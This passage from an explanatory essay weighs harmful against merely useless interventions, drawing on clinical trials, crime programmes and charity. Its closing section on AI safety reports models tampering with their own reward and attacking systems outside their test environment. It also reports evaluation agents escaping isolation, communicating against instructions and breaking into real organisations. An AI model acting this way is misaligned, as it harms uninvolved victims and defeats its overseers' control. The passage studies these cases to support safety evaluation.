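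The board for the VEST trial faced a similar trend and decided to continue. VEST tested vesnarinone in 3,833 people with advanced heart failure. In an earlier small trial, 13 patients had died on a 60 mg dose and 33 on placebo, and patients and cardiologists were enthusiastic about the drug. In VEST, deaths on vesnarinone began to outnumber deaths on placebo. Eventually a benefit was extremely unlikely, but harm was not yet established. Stopping then would have left doctors with one very promising trial and one inconclusive one. By the end, 292 patients had died on 60 mg and 242 on placebo, a significant difference (p = 0.023).

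DeMets and colleagues think both decisions can be right. For a treatment in early testing, ruling out a worthwhile benefit may be enough, because patients can move on to other options. Finding out whether a treatment is neutral or harmful matters more if it is already popular or relieves symptoms. A patient might accept a drug that makes daily life easier and has no effect on survival, but refuse it if it shortens life.

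### Outcomes that leave out the harm

The CAST investigators counted deaths. Researchers in an earlier pilot study had measured irregular heartbeats, confirmed that the drugs suppressed them and seen no sign of major toxicity. The drugs would have looked successful on that evidence alone.

*Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a trial in which this happened. Researchers gave lorcainide, another drug for irregular heartbeats, to 48 people with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47. Within six weeks, nine people on lorcainide and one on placebo had died. The researchers nevertheless reported that lorcainide was effective against irregular heartbeats, and noted that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival. Their sixth-week comparison left out everyone who had died. It found severe irregularities in 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients they could still examine, compared with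 13 of 34 on placebo.

Harm can also go uncounted because it happens before the comparison starts. In the original CAST trial, everyone took an active drug during the opening weeks, so nobody could tell whether the drugs had caused the deaths in that period. After April 1989 the investigators continued with moricizine alone in CAST-II, and gave some patients a placebo from the first day. During the first two weeks, 17 people died suddenly on moricizine and 3 on placebo.

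In the long-term phase, by contrast, results on moricizine and placebo did not differ significantly. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports 49 deaths and cardiac arrests from irregular heartbeats on moricizine and 42 on placebo (p = 0.40). Under the original design, this would have been the only randomized comparison, and moricizine would probably have been recorded as having no effect.

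A trial of daclizumab as a treatment for a complication of transplants had a null result on its main outcome, but the researchers stopped the trial because more patients were dying on the drug.

Some harms take years to appear. Observational studies had suggested that beta-carotene, a nutrient the body turns into vitamin A, might prevent lung cancer. Finnish researchers tested it in about 29,000 male heavy smokers. After several years, 474 men on beta-carotene had developed lung cancer, compared with 402 on placebo, a difference of about 2.4 standard errors. Had the trial ended after a quarter as many cases, in the same proportions, the difference would have been about 1.2 standard errors, a null result. Many scientists did not believe the finding until an American trial in smokers and asbestos workers produced a similar one.

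Welsh and Rocque note that evaluators of crime prevention programmes usually follow participants for only six or twelve months. *Unintended Consequences of Crime Prevention* describes how participants and administrators praised the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, McCord's best-known case of harm. The poor results emerged only when she traced the boys about thirty years later. But an effect can also disappear over a longer follow-up. One programme of nurse visits to young families had reduced delinquency when the children were 15, but the difference was gone at 19.

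An evaluation can miss harm that falls on people outside the programme. Suppose a school gives some pupils extra lessons, which leaves their teacher less time to prepare for the whole class. If the extra lessons achieve nothing, both groups fall behind equally and the comparison shows no effect. If the lessons only make up for the loss, the chosen pupils end the year where they would have been anyway and their classmates end it behind, so the comparison shows a benefit although nobody has gained. Randomization does not solve this, because the comparison group no longer represents what would have happened without the programme.

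### "Does it work?"

McCord (2003) argued in *Cures That Harm* that evaluators who asked only whether a programme worked were asking too narrow a question. The answer is "no" both for a programme that achieves nothing and for one that turns boys towards crime. An official who hears "no" may keep a popular programme because it seems to do no damage, or run it again with better staff.

McCord compared social programmes with medicines. A British trade group had publicly reprimanded the drug company Pfizer for promoting medicines for unapproved uses, because nobody had properly tested their safety for those uses. McCord thought no such reprimand was possible in social policy. Unless evaluators examined safety as well as efficacy, she wrote, choosing a programme would remain "a dangerous guess". She also pointed out that nobody could use public data to check whether a type of programme avoided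 harming its participants or their communities.

McCord believed that harms often went unreported even when evaluators found them. Of the 22 studies that Welsh and Rocque identified as finding harm, 15 were unpublished, which they consider consistent with her view. However, they do not say how many of the other 552 studies were unpublished. If two-thirds of those were also unpublished dissertations and government reports, harmful results would be no less likely than other results to reach a journal. The figure is a good reason to search outside journals, but it does not prove that anyone suppressed harmful results.

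McCord also saw the possibility of harm as an argument for randomized experiments. Some people object that these experiments deny the comparison group a useful service. That objection is much weaker if the service might be harmful, and evaluators who watch an experiment closely can stop it when participants begin to do worse.

### An average of zero

Even a large, well-measured trial estimates an average effect, which can be zero when the treatment helps some people and harms others. Suppose half the users shown a website's old design click on a link, and half of those shown the new design do too. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have won over every user who would not have clicked and put off every user who would have. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out how much a trial can reveal about the share of people harmed.

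For an outcome that is either a success or a failure, there are four possibilities for each person.

| | Would succeed with treatment | Would fail with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| **Would succeed without treatment** | Unaffected | Harmed |
| **Would fail without treatment** | Helped | Unaffected |

Let p₀ be the success rate without treatment and p₁ the success rate with it. A trial estimates both rates, but nobody can see what would have happened to the same person in the other group. The people harmed all belong to the group who would succeed without treatment, so their share cannot exceed p₀. They would all fail with treatment, so their share cannot exceed 1 − p₁ either. Finally, the change in the success rate, p₁ − p₀, equals the share helped minus the share harmed. If the success rate falls, at least p₀ − p₁ must have been harmed. Therefore:

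max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

When the success rate is 50% both with and without the intervention, anywhere from 0 to 50% of people may have been harmed, with an equal share helped. The share harmed would be 25% if each person's outcome with the intervention were independent of their outcome without it. Adding more patients would make the estimates of the two rates more precise, but it would not narrow the 0 to 50% range.

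Of patients on placebo, 96.5% avoided death and cardiac arrest, compared with 91.7% of those on encainide or flecainide. Ignoring chance, the drugs harmed between 4.8% and 8.3% of patients and may have saved up to 3.5%. In COURAGE, the stent trial, about 81.5% of patients without an initial stent avoided death and heart attack, compared with 81.0% of those with one, so initial stenting could have harmed anywhere from 0.5% to 19% of patients.

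The limits only describe what the data allow, and the upper limit for COURAGE is hard to believe. It would mean that stents caused every death and heart attack in the stent group and would have prevented every one in the other group. When the average effect is null, widespread harm is possible only if the treatment helps almost exactly as many people as it harms, which would be quite a coincidence for a treatment with powerful effects in both directions.

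Researchers can narrow the range for the share of patients harmed by calculating the limits separately for different groups of patients and then averaging them. Suppose half the patients are young and half are old, and half of each group would recover without treatment. With treatment, 70% of the young and 30% of the old recover. The overall recovery rate is 50% either way, so the trial looks null. But the treatment harmed at least 20% of the old patients, or 10% of everyone. It harmed at most 30% of the young and 50% of the old, or 40% of everyone, so the range narrows from 0–50% to 10–40%.

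Kallus applied this method to a French experiment that compared standard unemployment benefits with publicly run and privately run job counselling, measuring whether people found work within six months. Public counselling did slightly better than private on average, so an official might reasonably have switched everyone to it. The averages alone left open the possibility that the switch would harm nobody. When Kallus added information about participants from before the programme, the lower limit on the share of people harmed rose above zero, and so did its confidence interval. Some people who would have found work with private counselling must therefore have remained unemployed with public counselling. The same was true of moving people from standard benefits to either kind of counselling.

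More people may still have gained from counselling than lost, so it was not necessarily harmful overall. The result also does not show who lost out. To find them, Kallus suggests starting with the groups whose average outcome was worse. He assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, which is doubtful for job counselling if participants compete for the same vacancies.

### Harm announced too readily

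Looking for people harmed by a treatment can produce the opposite error, making a helpful treatment seem harmful. Early in ISIS-1, a trial of the beta-blocker atenolol after a heart attack, the board saw more deaths on the drug than on placebo, a difference of two standard errors, but let the trial continue. Among the 16,000 patients eventually followed, atenolol reduced deaths by 15%. DeMets and colleagues say that such complete reversals are uncommon, but that early signs of harm often fade.

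CAST had a milder version of the same problem. In September 1988 the board saw 19 sudden deaths in one group and 3 in the other. The groups were identified only by code, and the board chose not to find out which one was taking the drugs. Those figures would have crossed the boundary for harm, but clinics had not yet reported every death. The complete figures for that date were 22 and 10, which would not have crossed it. The incomplete reports showed the right direction but greatly exaggerated the difference.

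Each subgroup adds another opportunity for a false alarm. If a treatment has no effect on anyone and researchers examine ten separate subgroups, there is a 22% chance that at least one will show significant harm. With twenty subgroups, the chance is 40%. Examining each subgroup several times during the trial raises the chance further.

A significant harm in one subgroup and none in another also doesn't show that the treatment affects the two differently. Suppose a drug appears to raise the death rate by 2 percentage points in women and not at all in men, with a standard error of 0.9 points for each. The result in women is significant (p = 0.03), but the overall result is not (p = 0.12), and neither is the difference between women and men (2 points, with a standard error of about 1.3; p = 0.12). It would be premature to announce that the drug is dangerous for women, or that it is safe for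 them. DeMets and colleagues recommend testing the difference between subgroups directly, and ending part of a trial because of a subgroup result only in the most exceptional circumstances.

In a trial of ketanserin in 3,899 people with poor circulation in the legs, the trial's board found that among patients also taking diuretics that lower the body's potassium, 35 had died on ketanserin and 15 on placebo. There was no such trend among the other patients. The board stopped the trial for patients on those diuretics. The difference was large, and an interaction between two drugs is a more credible explanation than most subgroup findings have. But the difference could still have been partly luck, because it was found by looking at the data repeatedly and searching through subgroups.

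The HERS trial of hormone therapy after menopause shows how difficult it can be to tell harm from no effect. Researchers gave hormones or a placebo to about 2,700 women with heart disease, hoping to prevent further heart trouble. After a year, heart attacks and deaths from heart disease were 1.8 times as common on hormones as on placebo. The board monitoring the trial let it continue, and after four years the relative risk was 0.99, with a confidence interval from 0.8 to 1.2. If the board had stopped the trial after a year, doctors would have concluded that hormones were dangerous for the heart. But the four-year figure could hide a real early harm that a later benefit offset. The investigators therefore advised women with heart disease not to start hormones for their hearts, but thought that those already taking them might reasonably continue.

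Blood clots in the veins were also more common among participants taking hormones, and during the middle years of HERS that difference crossed its stopping boundary. DeMets, Furberg and Friedman report that the board let the trial continue but advised the investigators to tell every participant about the risk, change the protocol to reduce it and publish the clot data. The data appeared in 1997, before the trial had answered its question about heart disease.

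## How much worse is a harmful intervention than a useless one?

Mistaking a harm for a null matters little if harms are rare and small, and a great deal if one harm can outweigh many successes. To compare them, let p be the chance that an intervention brings a benefit of size B, r the chance that it does harm of size H, and c its cost, all in the same units. Its expected value, the average result over many interventions with the same odds, is:

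expected value = pB − rH − c

The chance that the intervention does nothing, 1 − p − r, has no term of its own in the expected value. It matters only because it limits the probability left for benefit and harm. Moving ten percentage points from benefit to no effect lowers the expected value by 0.1B, and moving them from no effect to harm lowers it by a further 0.1H. If the harm is as large as the benefit, the difference in value between a success and a harmful intervention is twice the difference between a success and a useless one.

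The ratio between the two losses is larger when we compare both interventions with not trying at all. A useless intervention loses its cost, c, and a harmful one loses that cost plus the harm, H + c. If the cost is a twentieth of the hoped-for benefit and the harm is as large as that benefit, the harmful intervention is 21 times as bad as the useless one.

### What a 40% failure rate leaves open

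The 2013 survey of medical reversals found that 40% of tests of established practices overturned the practice. Suppose 40% of a hospital's treatments would likewise be overturned, the other 60% each bring a benefit B, and cost is negligible. The expected value of a treatment is 0.6B if the overturned treatments all do nothing, but 0.6B − 0.4B, or 0.2B, if each does harm equal to the benefit. The hospital would therefore do three times as much good in the first case as in the second, with the same reversal rate.

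In the crime-prevention data, 5.3% of the failures were significant harms. At that share, r is 2.1% and the expected value is about 0.58B, close to the value when all failures are null. The table also shows two shares from twenty medical reversals, of which 15% did significantly worse on the intended outcome and 35% did so on at least one outcome.

| Harms as a share of failures | r | Expected value if H = B | How large H must be before the treatment is not worth trying |
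|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.60B | no harm to weigh |
| 5.3% | 2.1% | 0.58B | 28B |
| 15% | 6% | 0.54B | 10B |
| 35% | 14% | 0.46B | 4.3B |
| 100% | 40% | 0.20B | 1.5B |

The last column is pB ÷ r, which leaves out the cost of treatment. If the treatment costs half as much as its benefit is worth, the figure in the second row falls to about 5B, because the cost cancels most of the expected benefit. The 60% is also probably too high, since the survey found that only 38% of the tests reaffirmed the practice. With p at 38%, the 28 falls to about 18.

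When harms are as rare as in the crime-prevention data and of ordinary size, most of the total loss comes from interventions that do nothing. Compared with a treatment that always works, each null loses the average benefit, B, and each harm loses B plus the average harm, H. The data had about 18 nulls for every significant harm, so harms would account for more of the total loss than nulls only if H were more than about 17 times B.

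### What a null costs

A useless intervention most obviously wastes money, as with the expensive cancer drug bevacizumab. The loss is whatever that money would otherwise have bought, so c should be the value of the best alternative, not just the price.

Suppose a clinic can afford only one of two programmes. The first has a 36% chance of helping 100 patients and otherwise does nothing, while the second is certain to help 50. The first harms nobody, but it helps only 36 patients on average, so choosing it over the second has an expected net value of −14 patients helped. This loss is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients who missed out.

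A useless intervention can also give false reassurance. A smoke alarm that never sounds does not start fires, but a family that trusts it may take less care with the stove. If so, they are worse off than they would have been with no alarm, and the apparent null should be counted under r. A placebo-controlled trial would miss this effect because people in both groups believe they may have protection. Open trials such as COURAGE are better at detecting it because patients know which treatment they received and can change their behaviour accordingly. Neither kind of trial would show whether officials or donors stop looking for a solution because they think they have one.

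### What makes harm worse than it first appears

People can limit the total harm by stopping a programme once they know it is harmful. If a programme does one unit of harm a year, and the harm ends when its managers stop it after two years, the total is two units. If the damage is permanent and people live with it for thirty years, the total is thirty units, even though the measured harm in the first year was the same. The H in the formula therefore has to cover the whole duration of the harm, but most studies measure only the beginning.

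A harmful treatment hurts more people the longer its harm goes undetected. At the death rates in the CRASH trial, steroids for head injury caused about 3,200 extra deaths for every 100,000 patients treated, and doctors had used them for decades. The Wingspan brain stent did more damage per patient, but Medicare paid for it only within a randomized trial, which limited how many patients received it.

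Some harms go undetected because the measure of success improves as the harm grows. *Effective Altruism's Blind Spot*, an essay on a forum about effective charity, describes officials who paid a small sum for every rat tail. People cut off the tails and released the rats, or bred rats for the reward. An official who counted tails would have thought the scheme was working.

Harm may also fall on people who never agreed to the risk. Patients who would mind a drug's side effects most will tend to refuse it if they can, so consent prevents some of the worst cases. People outside a programme have no such choice, and may get none of the benefit. In *Risky Giving*, the philosopher Theron Pummer quotes fellow philosopher Leif Wenar's list of such risks in foreign aid. For example, aid may strengthen autocrats and warlords, or weaken public services and delay political reform, harming people who have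 never dealt with the charity.

### When is it worth testing first?

For someone who would otherwise go ahead, a perfectly accurate test is worth rH + (1 − p)c, the expected harm plus the expected spending on interventions that don't help. In the hospital example, with no costs, the test is worth nothing if all the failures are nulls. If every failure does as much harm as a success does good, the test is worth 0.4B and triples the expected value of a treatment from 0.2B to 0.6B.

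But tests take time, and people who would have benefited go without in the meantime. Suppose an intervention could reach 10,000 people a year for ten years. There is a 60% chance that it helps each of them by one unit and a chance r that it harms each of them by h units. A small, perfectly accurate trial takes two years, and the intervention costs nothing. The table compares the expected results, leaving out the few people in the trial. In the last column, the intervention keeps affecting people after its managers try to withdraw it, as a species released into the wild might.

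| Strategy | If people can stop the intervention | If nobody can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now and never test | 60,000 − 100,000rh | 60,000 − 100,000rh |
| Adopt now and test at the same time | 60,000 − 20,000rh | 60,000 − 100,000rh |
| Test first, then adopt only if it helps | 48,000 | 48,000 |

If people can stop the intervention, testing first is better than adopting and testing together only when rh is above 0.6, and at that level the intervention has a negative expected value anyway. If nobody can stop it, testing first is better once rh is above 0.12. With r at 2.1%, the harm that justifies waiting is 28 times the benefit if people can stop, and less than six times if they cannot. When 40% of interventions do harm equal to the benefit, adopting and testing together is better than waiting if people can stop (52,000 units against 48,000), but worse if they cannot (20,000 against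 48,000).

Waiting can also do irreversible harm, since the 12,000 units of benefit lost during the two-year trial may include lives the treatment would have saved. An intervention that nobody can withdraw may also be impossible to try on a small scale, which would rule out the option in the last row of the table.

Real tests are much weaker than the one in this example. At the median signal-to-noise ratio of the Cochrane trials, 87% of results are not significant, whether the treatment helps or harms. A cautious regulator might approve only treatments with a significant benefit, and a bolder one everything without a significant harm. The cautious rule stops nearly all harmful treatments but also rejects 87% of the helpful ones, while the bold rule approves nearly all helpful treatments but also 87% of the harmful ones. The rules differ only over non-significant results, which are equally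 likely from helpful and harmful treatments of the same strength, so these results give a regulator who looks only at significance no reason to change its mind. If costs are negligible, the bold rule is better when the expected value was positive before the test, and the cautious rule is better when it was negative.

Pummer discusses two ways for a worried donor to postpone the decision. The donor can save the money, let it grow and give it away when researchers understand the risks better, but might then never give at all. Or the donor can pay for research on charities now, which Pummer thinks carries "virtually no risk of harming others" and is likely to do considerable good in the long run. The research will do that good only if it is accurate enough to change where people give.

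### The other heavy tail

So far we have assumed that each intervention has one size of benefit and one size of harm, but real effects vary, and a few very large ones can dominate the total. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Effective altruism is a social movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping that do the most good. Its appeal depends largely on the Heavy Tail Hypothesis (Kokotajlo and Oprea 2020, *Counterproductive Altruism*), the claim that the best causes, interventions and charities do orders of magnitude more good than average ones and account for much of the good that altruists achieve.

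Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that the usual reasons for believing in a heavy tail of successes also support a heavy tail of disasters, in which the worst interventions do orders of magnitude more harm than moderately harmful ones. If so, a class of interventions could be harmful overall even though nearly every member helps. Imagine 1,000 projects, of which 999 each do one unit of good and one does 5,000 units of harm. The average project does about four units of harm, but the harm rate is only 0.1%. A researcher who evaluated 100 of them at random would have a 90% chance of missing the disaster and reporting that every project helped.

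This contradicts the shortcut of judging a class of interventions by its best member, which they attribute to William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement. The shortcut is reasonable for a donor who can reliably pick only that member, but dangerous for anyone who promotes the whole class or can't tell the best project from the worst in advance.

The crowding-out argument concerns a goal so valuable that achieving it would be one of the great successes. Someone who takes it on may succeed where nobody else would have. But they may also keep out a more competent group that might otherwise have noticed the need and done the work. If they keep that group out and then fail, the loss is as large as the success would have been.

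Suppose a goal has value V. Let a be the chance that it is achieved only because a newcomer joined, and b the chance that it fails only because the newcomer joined. The expected value of joining is (a − b)V. If V is 1,000, a is 5% and b is 1%, joining is worth 40. If b is 6% instead, joining is worth −10. A project can do harm without looking bad. A group with a 30% chance of success does harm on average if it displaces one with a 60% chance, and comparing its clients with a control group would not show the loss.

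Kokotajlo and Oprea show convincingly that the worst outcomes can be as large as the best ones, but they establish much less about how common the worst outcomes are. They allow that backfiring may be less likely than success, and if it is, joining still has a positive expected value. Crowding out alone can't do more harm than the good the displaced success would have done. A newcomer also sometimes attracts other people to a neglected problem, which would raise *a*.

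Many attempts to influence the distant future have the same structure. *The three peaks of the long term future*, another forum post, describes their possible results as a distribution with a peak far on the good side, a peak far on the bad side and a narrow one at zero. In one of its examples, a campaigner warns people about a potential weapon and so helps to cause the catastrophe they hoped to prevent. Suppose such an effort has a 0.2% chance of a huge benefit, a 0.1% chance of an equally huge harm and a 99.7% chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is 0.1% of the benefit. If the two small chances are swapped, the expected value is −0.1% of the benefit. Nobody could tell which case is true from the record of a hundred similar efforts, which would most likely all be null.

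The data-generating argument starts from how analysts estimate what a charity achieves per dollar. For a distributor of mosquito nets, an analyst multiplies many numbers, such as the nets bought per dollar, the share that people sleep under and the local risk of malaria. If these numbers vary independently, the logarithm of their product is a sum of many independent terms, which tends towards a bell curve. The product is then roughly log-normal, with a long tail of very large values. Kokotajlo and Oprea conclude that the effectiveness of charities should be at least this heavy-tailed.

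If every factor is positive, their product is also positive, so the distribution has no negative tail. If five factors can each be either ½ or 2, their product ranges from 1/32 to 32. The best charity is then 1,024 times as effective as the worst, but the worst still does a little good. A log-normal curve likewise approaches zero at the low end but never crosses it. A product of positive factors therefore predicts many interventions that achieve almost nothing and none that do harm.

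A negative tail requires a further assumption, such as a factor that can change the sign of an effect. The rat bounty had such a factor, because once people were breeding rats, a more generous or better advertised bounty would have meant more rats. If an intervention's sign is independent of its size, and a share s of interventions have the wrong sign, the negative tail is a smaller copy of the positive one. Some harms are then enormous, but the average effect is (1 − 2s) times the average size, which is positive as long as fewer than half the interventions backfire.

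If most interventions in a class help but the average effect is harmful, the harmful effects must be larger on average than the helpful ones. Suppose 90% of interventions have effects of size 1, and 2% of those do harm. The other 10% are bold schemes with effects of size 100, and 60% of those do harm. About 92% of the interventions help, but the average effect is −1.1.

Harm may instead be a separate quantity to subtract from the benefit. Mosquito nets reduce malaria, but they could also lead to overfishing if people fish with them, a risk that Pummer notes the charity evaluator GiveWell has examined. Benefit and harm may each be a product of many factors, and their difference can have a tail on both sides. Suppose the benefit is log-normal with a median of 10 and the harm is log-normal with a median of 1, but the harm varies much more (a standard deviation of 2.5 on the logarithmic scale,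 against 1 for the benefit). About 80% of such interventions do more good than harm, but the average harm is 22.8 and the average benefit is only 16.5, so the interventions are harmful on average.

What Kokotajlo and Oprea describe is therefore mathematically possible, but whether it happens is an empirical question that depends on how widely harms vary and whether the boldest interventions backfire most. Even the heaviness of the positive tail is open to debate. A reading list from the Centre for Effective Altruism includes the question of how heavy-tailed impact is across interventions, fields and causes.

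There is also reason to expect fewer disasters than triumphs from people who are trying to help. Large changes to the world usually take long, deliberate effort, and these people direct their effort at the benefit, so an equally large harm would have to happen by accident. This argument is weaker for revolutions and other struggles for power, where part of the effort goes into defeating opponents and a failed attempt can leave lasting damage.

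If the negative tail is heavy, preventing a disaster is one of the best things an altruist can do. Kokotajlo and Oprea therefore want more research on downside risks, and suggest that stopping oneself or others from launching a project may sometimes be the most effective choice. Following that advice requires recognizing disasters in advance. Someone who blocks projects on weak evidence will also block some great successes, and in a heavy-tailed distribution those losses are just as hard to make up.

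### Does harm deserve extra weight?

On the expected-value view, H already measures how bad the harm is, and a death caused by a treatment counts the same as a death that a treatment would have prevented. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, accept imposing a risk if the overall result is likely to be best. Many other philosophers think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help them. In one of Pummer's examples, it is wrong to leave a child to drown in a pond, but worse to pull a child off her tricycle and drown her.

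He uses two invented cases to show where the views differ. In both, a hundred people have an illness, each has a 20% chance of surviving it, and the only way to give them a drug is through the water supply. In Risks to the Ill, the drug raises each person's chance of survival to 80%, after allowing for a 10% risk of fatal liver damage. In Risks to the Healthy, it raises that chance to 90%, but a hundred healthy people drink the same water and each run a 10% risk of dying from the drug.

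The three-outcome formula gives the same expected gain in both cases. When only the ill are exposed, 60 more of them survive. When healthy bystanders are exposed too, 70 more of the ill survive but 10 of the healthy die, for a net gain of 60. Yet many people would approve of putting the drug in the water only if the people at risk were also the ones who could benefit.

Giving imposed harm an extra weight w would separate them:

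weighted value = pB − wrH − c

In Risks to the Healthy, if a death caused by the drug counts as much as w deaths from the illness, the weighted gain is 70 − 10w, so rejecting the plan requires a weight above seven. An ordinary preference for doing no harm might justify a weight of two, at which the plan is still clearly worthwhile. In Risks to the Ill, the weight should be one, since each person accepts a small risk for a larger gain to themselves. For the hospital treatments, a weight of two would halve the break-even harm from 28 times the benefit to 14 times.

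Taken literally, "first, do no harm" makes w infinite, so any chance of harm rules out an intervention. Pummer finds that implausibly extreme because every action carries some risk to somebody. He thinks defenders of the maxim should instead hold that larger risks to bystanders require proportionally much larger benefits overall. He also thinks the wishes of those at risk matter, but that one objector among a hundred should not decide the question if the other ninety-nine strongly want the drug.

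When he applies these tests to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets, he finds little risk of serious harm. He adds that fighting malaria probably helps the whole region's economy, so many of the people exposed to side effects may also benefit.

The expected-value argument against setting the weight high is strong. A regulator who refused the drug in Risks to the Healthy would save 10 people but fail to save 70 others, who did not consent to going without it. However, the formula is reliable only if its estimates are, and people who are enthusiastic about a project tend to underestimate r. A rule against doing harm can protect the public from that bias even if it is not correct as a moral principle.

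That reason for caution is better handled by raising the estimate of r, just as permanent damage and late detection should be included in H. Adding a weight for the same reasons after making those corrections counts them twice. The weight should reflect only the moral difference between causing a harm and failing to prevent one, and it should be highest when the people exposed to the risk have not agreed to it and have no prospect of benefiting.

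## What do wasted and harmful efforts look like in AI safety?

To weigh benefits against harms, people need at least a rough idea of how likely each is, but in AI safety they often disagree even about whether an effort has helped or harmed on balance. Researchers can train two copies of a model differently and compare them, but they can't rerun the past ten years without a particular company. The table lists efforts by how hard it is to establish their sign, starting with the easiest.

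| Effort and its aim | Compared with | A null would mean | Net harm would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to correct bad behaviour | The same model without the training | It behaves no differently | It behaves worse, or loses abilities worth more than the improvement |
| Testing a model's hacking skills, to choose safeguards before release | No tests, or tests in a properly sealed environment | The results change no decision | The tests do more damage than their warnings prevent |
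| Voluntary commitments, to limit risky development | The same companies without a commitment | Companies act as they would have anyway | Other people relax their precautions by more than the companies add |
| Early research on training models with human feedback, to make them do what people want | A history in which safety researchers worked on something else | Others develop the method at about the same time | It speeds up dangerous capabilities more than it improves safety |
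| Founding AI companies that care more about safety | The same people working elsewhere | The industry moves at the same speed with the same care | The extra competition costs more safety than the founders add |

### Training methods that researchers can test

An alignment failure is an AI model's tendency to act against the wishes or interests of the people it should serve, for example by deceiving them or obeying instructions hidden in a document. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten such failures. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, proposed ways to train small open models, tried each one for about 30 minutes and built on whatever worked.

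For each test of a failure, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A share near zero is a null result, and a negative share is a harm. But the agents competed on the geometric mean of three to five tests, which drops to zero if the model fails to improve on any one of them. A method that made the model worse therefore got the same score as one that did nothing. This score is fine for finding the best method, but nobody can calculate a harm rate from it.

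For all ten failures, the winning methods beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen. In a separate audit, another AI model tried to provoke the bad behaviour in conversation and rated the worst of it from 1 to 10. Training cut the rating from 8.7 to 2.1 for hidden instructions and from 7.5 to 5.7 for deception. But one of the lowest-ranked methods for reducing deception raised the rating to 8.1, a statistically significant harm, although its average on the agents' own tests was slightly positive.

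The researchers also measured side effects on general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following. They rejected a method only if the 95% interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the interval for the untrained model's. All ten winning methods passed, even though instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of them.

Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is significant. Chen and colleagues estimate that their rule catches only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. If the two scores are about equally precise, the threshold for an ordinary 5% test is 1/√2 times as large, or about 8 to 9 points, so all five of the large drops would probably be significant. The direction of the changes is also hard to attribute to chance. If training had no effect on instruction following, all ten scores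 would fall about once in 1,024 times, or once in 32 if we count each of the five underlying models only once.

Anthropic nevertheless announced that the fixes came "without degrading capabilities". As with the trial of novices in the laboratory, that reads too much into a null result. The researchers more cautiously write that their rule excludes a collapse in abilities but doesn't certify that abilities are unchanged. A model that deceives people much less and follows instructions somewhat less well may still be better overall. But the researchers tested only three abilities, and did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

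A model can look safe simply by refusing requests. In one experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, the researchers rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On one safety test, the rejected methods closed 80% of the gap, while the accepted ones closed 29%. In the worst case, the model complied with 6% of harmless requests. Without the check on refusals, some of the most damaging methods would have looked the most successful.

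Correcting one failure might also worsen another, so in two longer experiments on larger models, the researchers scored ten kinds of bad behaviour together. On the smaller model, 135 of 340 attempts made it more willing to give dangerous help, but only two made any of the ten behaviours significantly worse. Estimates with the wrong sign were common but significant harms were rare, as in medicine.

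Anthropic has also compared a model before and after training that it expected to do harm. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how researchers trained the model on 80 practice tasks where models can score well by cheating. In simulations, the trained model attacked systems outside its test environment and tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the model did not misbehave as much.

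This is good evidence that removing such tasks from training is helpful rather than useless. It doesn't show how much harm Anthropic's clean-up has prevented, because every task in the experiment was flawed, whereas reviewers had flagged a little over 10% of the tasks in the company's normal mix.

All these comparisons require a test for the failure in question. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways research by AI agents could disappoint where no good test exists. The agents and their human colleagues might find no solution, in which case everyone would know that the next system was unsafe. Or they might produce convincing work with serious errors that nobody notices. The system would be unaligned either way, but in the second case a company might deploy it when it would otherwise have held it back.

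### Safety tests that broke into real organisations

AI companies test new models' hacking skills to learn which safeguards to add before release. In 2026, some of these tests harmed organisations that had no part in them.

In July, OpenAI models taking such a test got out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They obtained a limited amount of private data and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

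The three investigators came from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and did not check the company's own report. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in passages they point out.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Among 141,006 test runs, it found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, which belonged to three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. The company later found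 a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed.

Both companies then slowed down. OpenAI locked away the model most responsible, delayed its most advanced training runs and called the incident a "warning shot". Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests the day it found the first signs of trouble, and later paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By the end of August it had restarted the tests and most of the training, with live monitoring and stricter rules for outside testers.

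The tests did harm, because the intrusions happened and the victims had never agreed to the risk, but this does not show that the tests were harmful on balance. Their warnings may reduce the probability of a later, larger incident. Leaving out the cost of testing, the tests did more good than harm if the expected damage this prevents is greater than the damage they did. If the later incident would do a thousand times as much damage as the tests, a reduction of more than 0.1 percentage points is enough. Nobody has measured the reduction, and a pause contributes to it only if companies use the time to make a later incident less likely.

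The answer also depends on what the tests are compared with. Without any tests, these intrusions would probably not have happened. Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it believes those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. But OpenAI's agents had already started communicating without permission and reaching the internet during training in May, so cancelling the July tests would not have removed the underlying problem.

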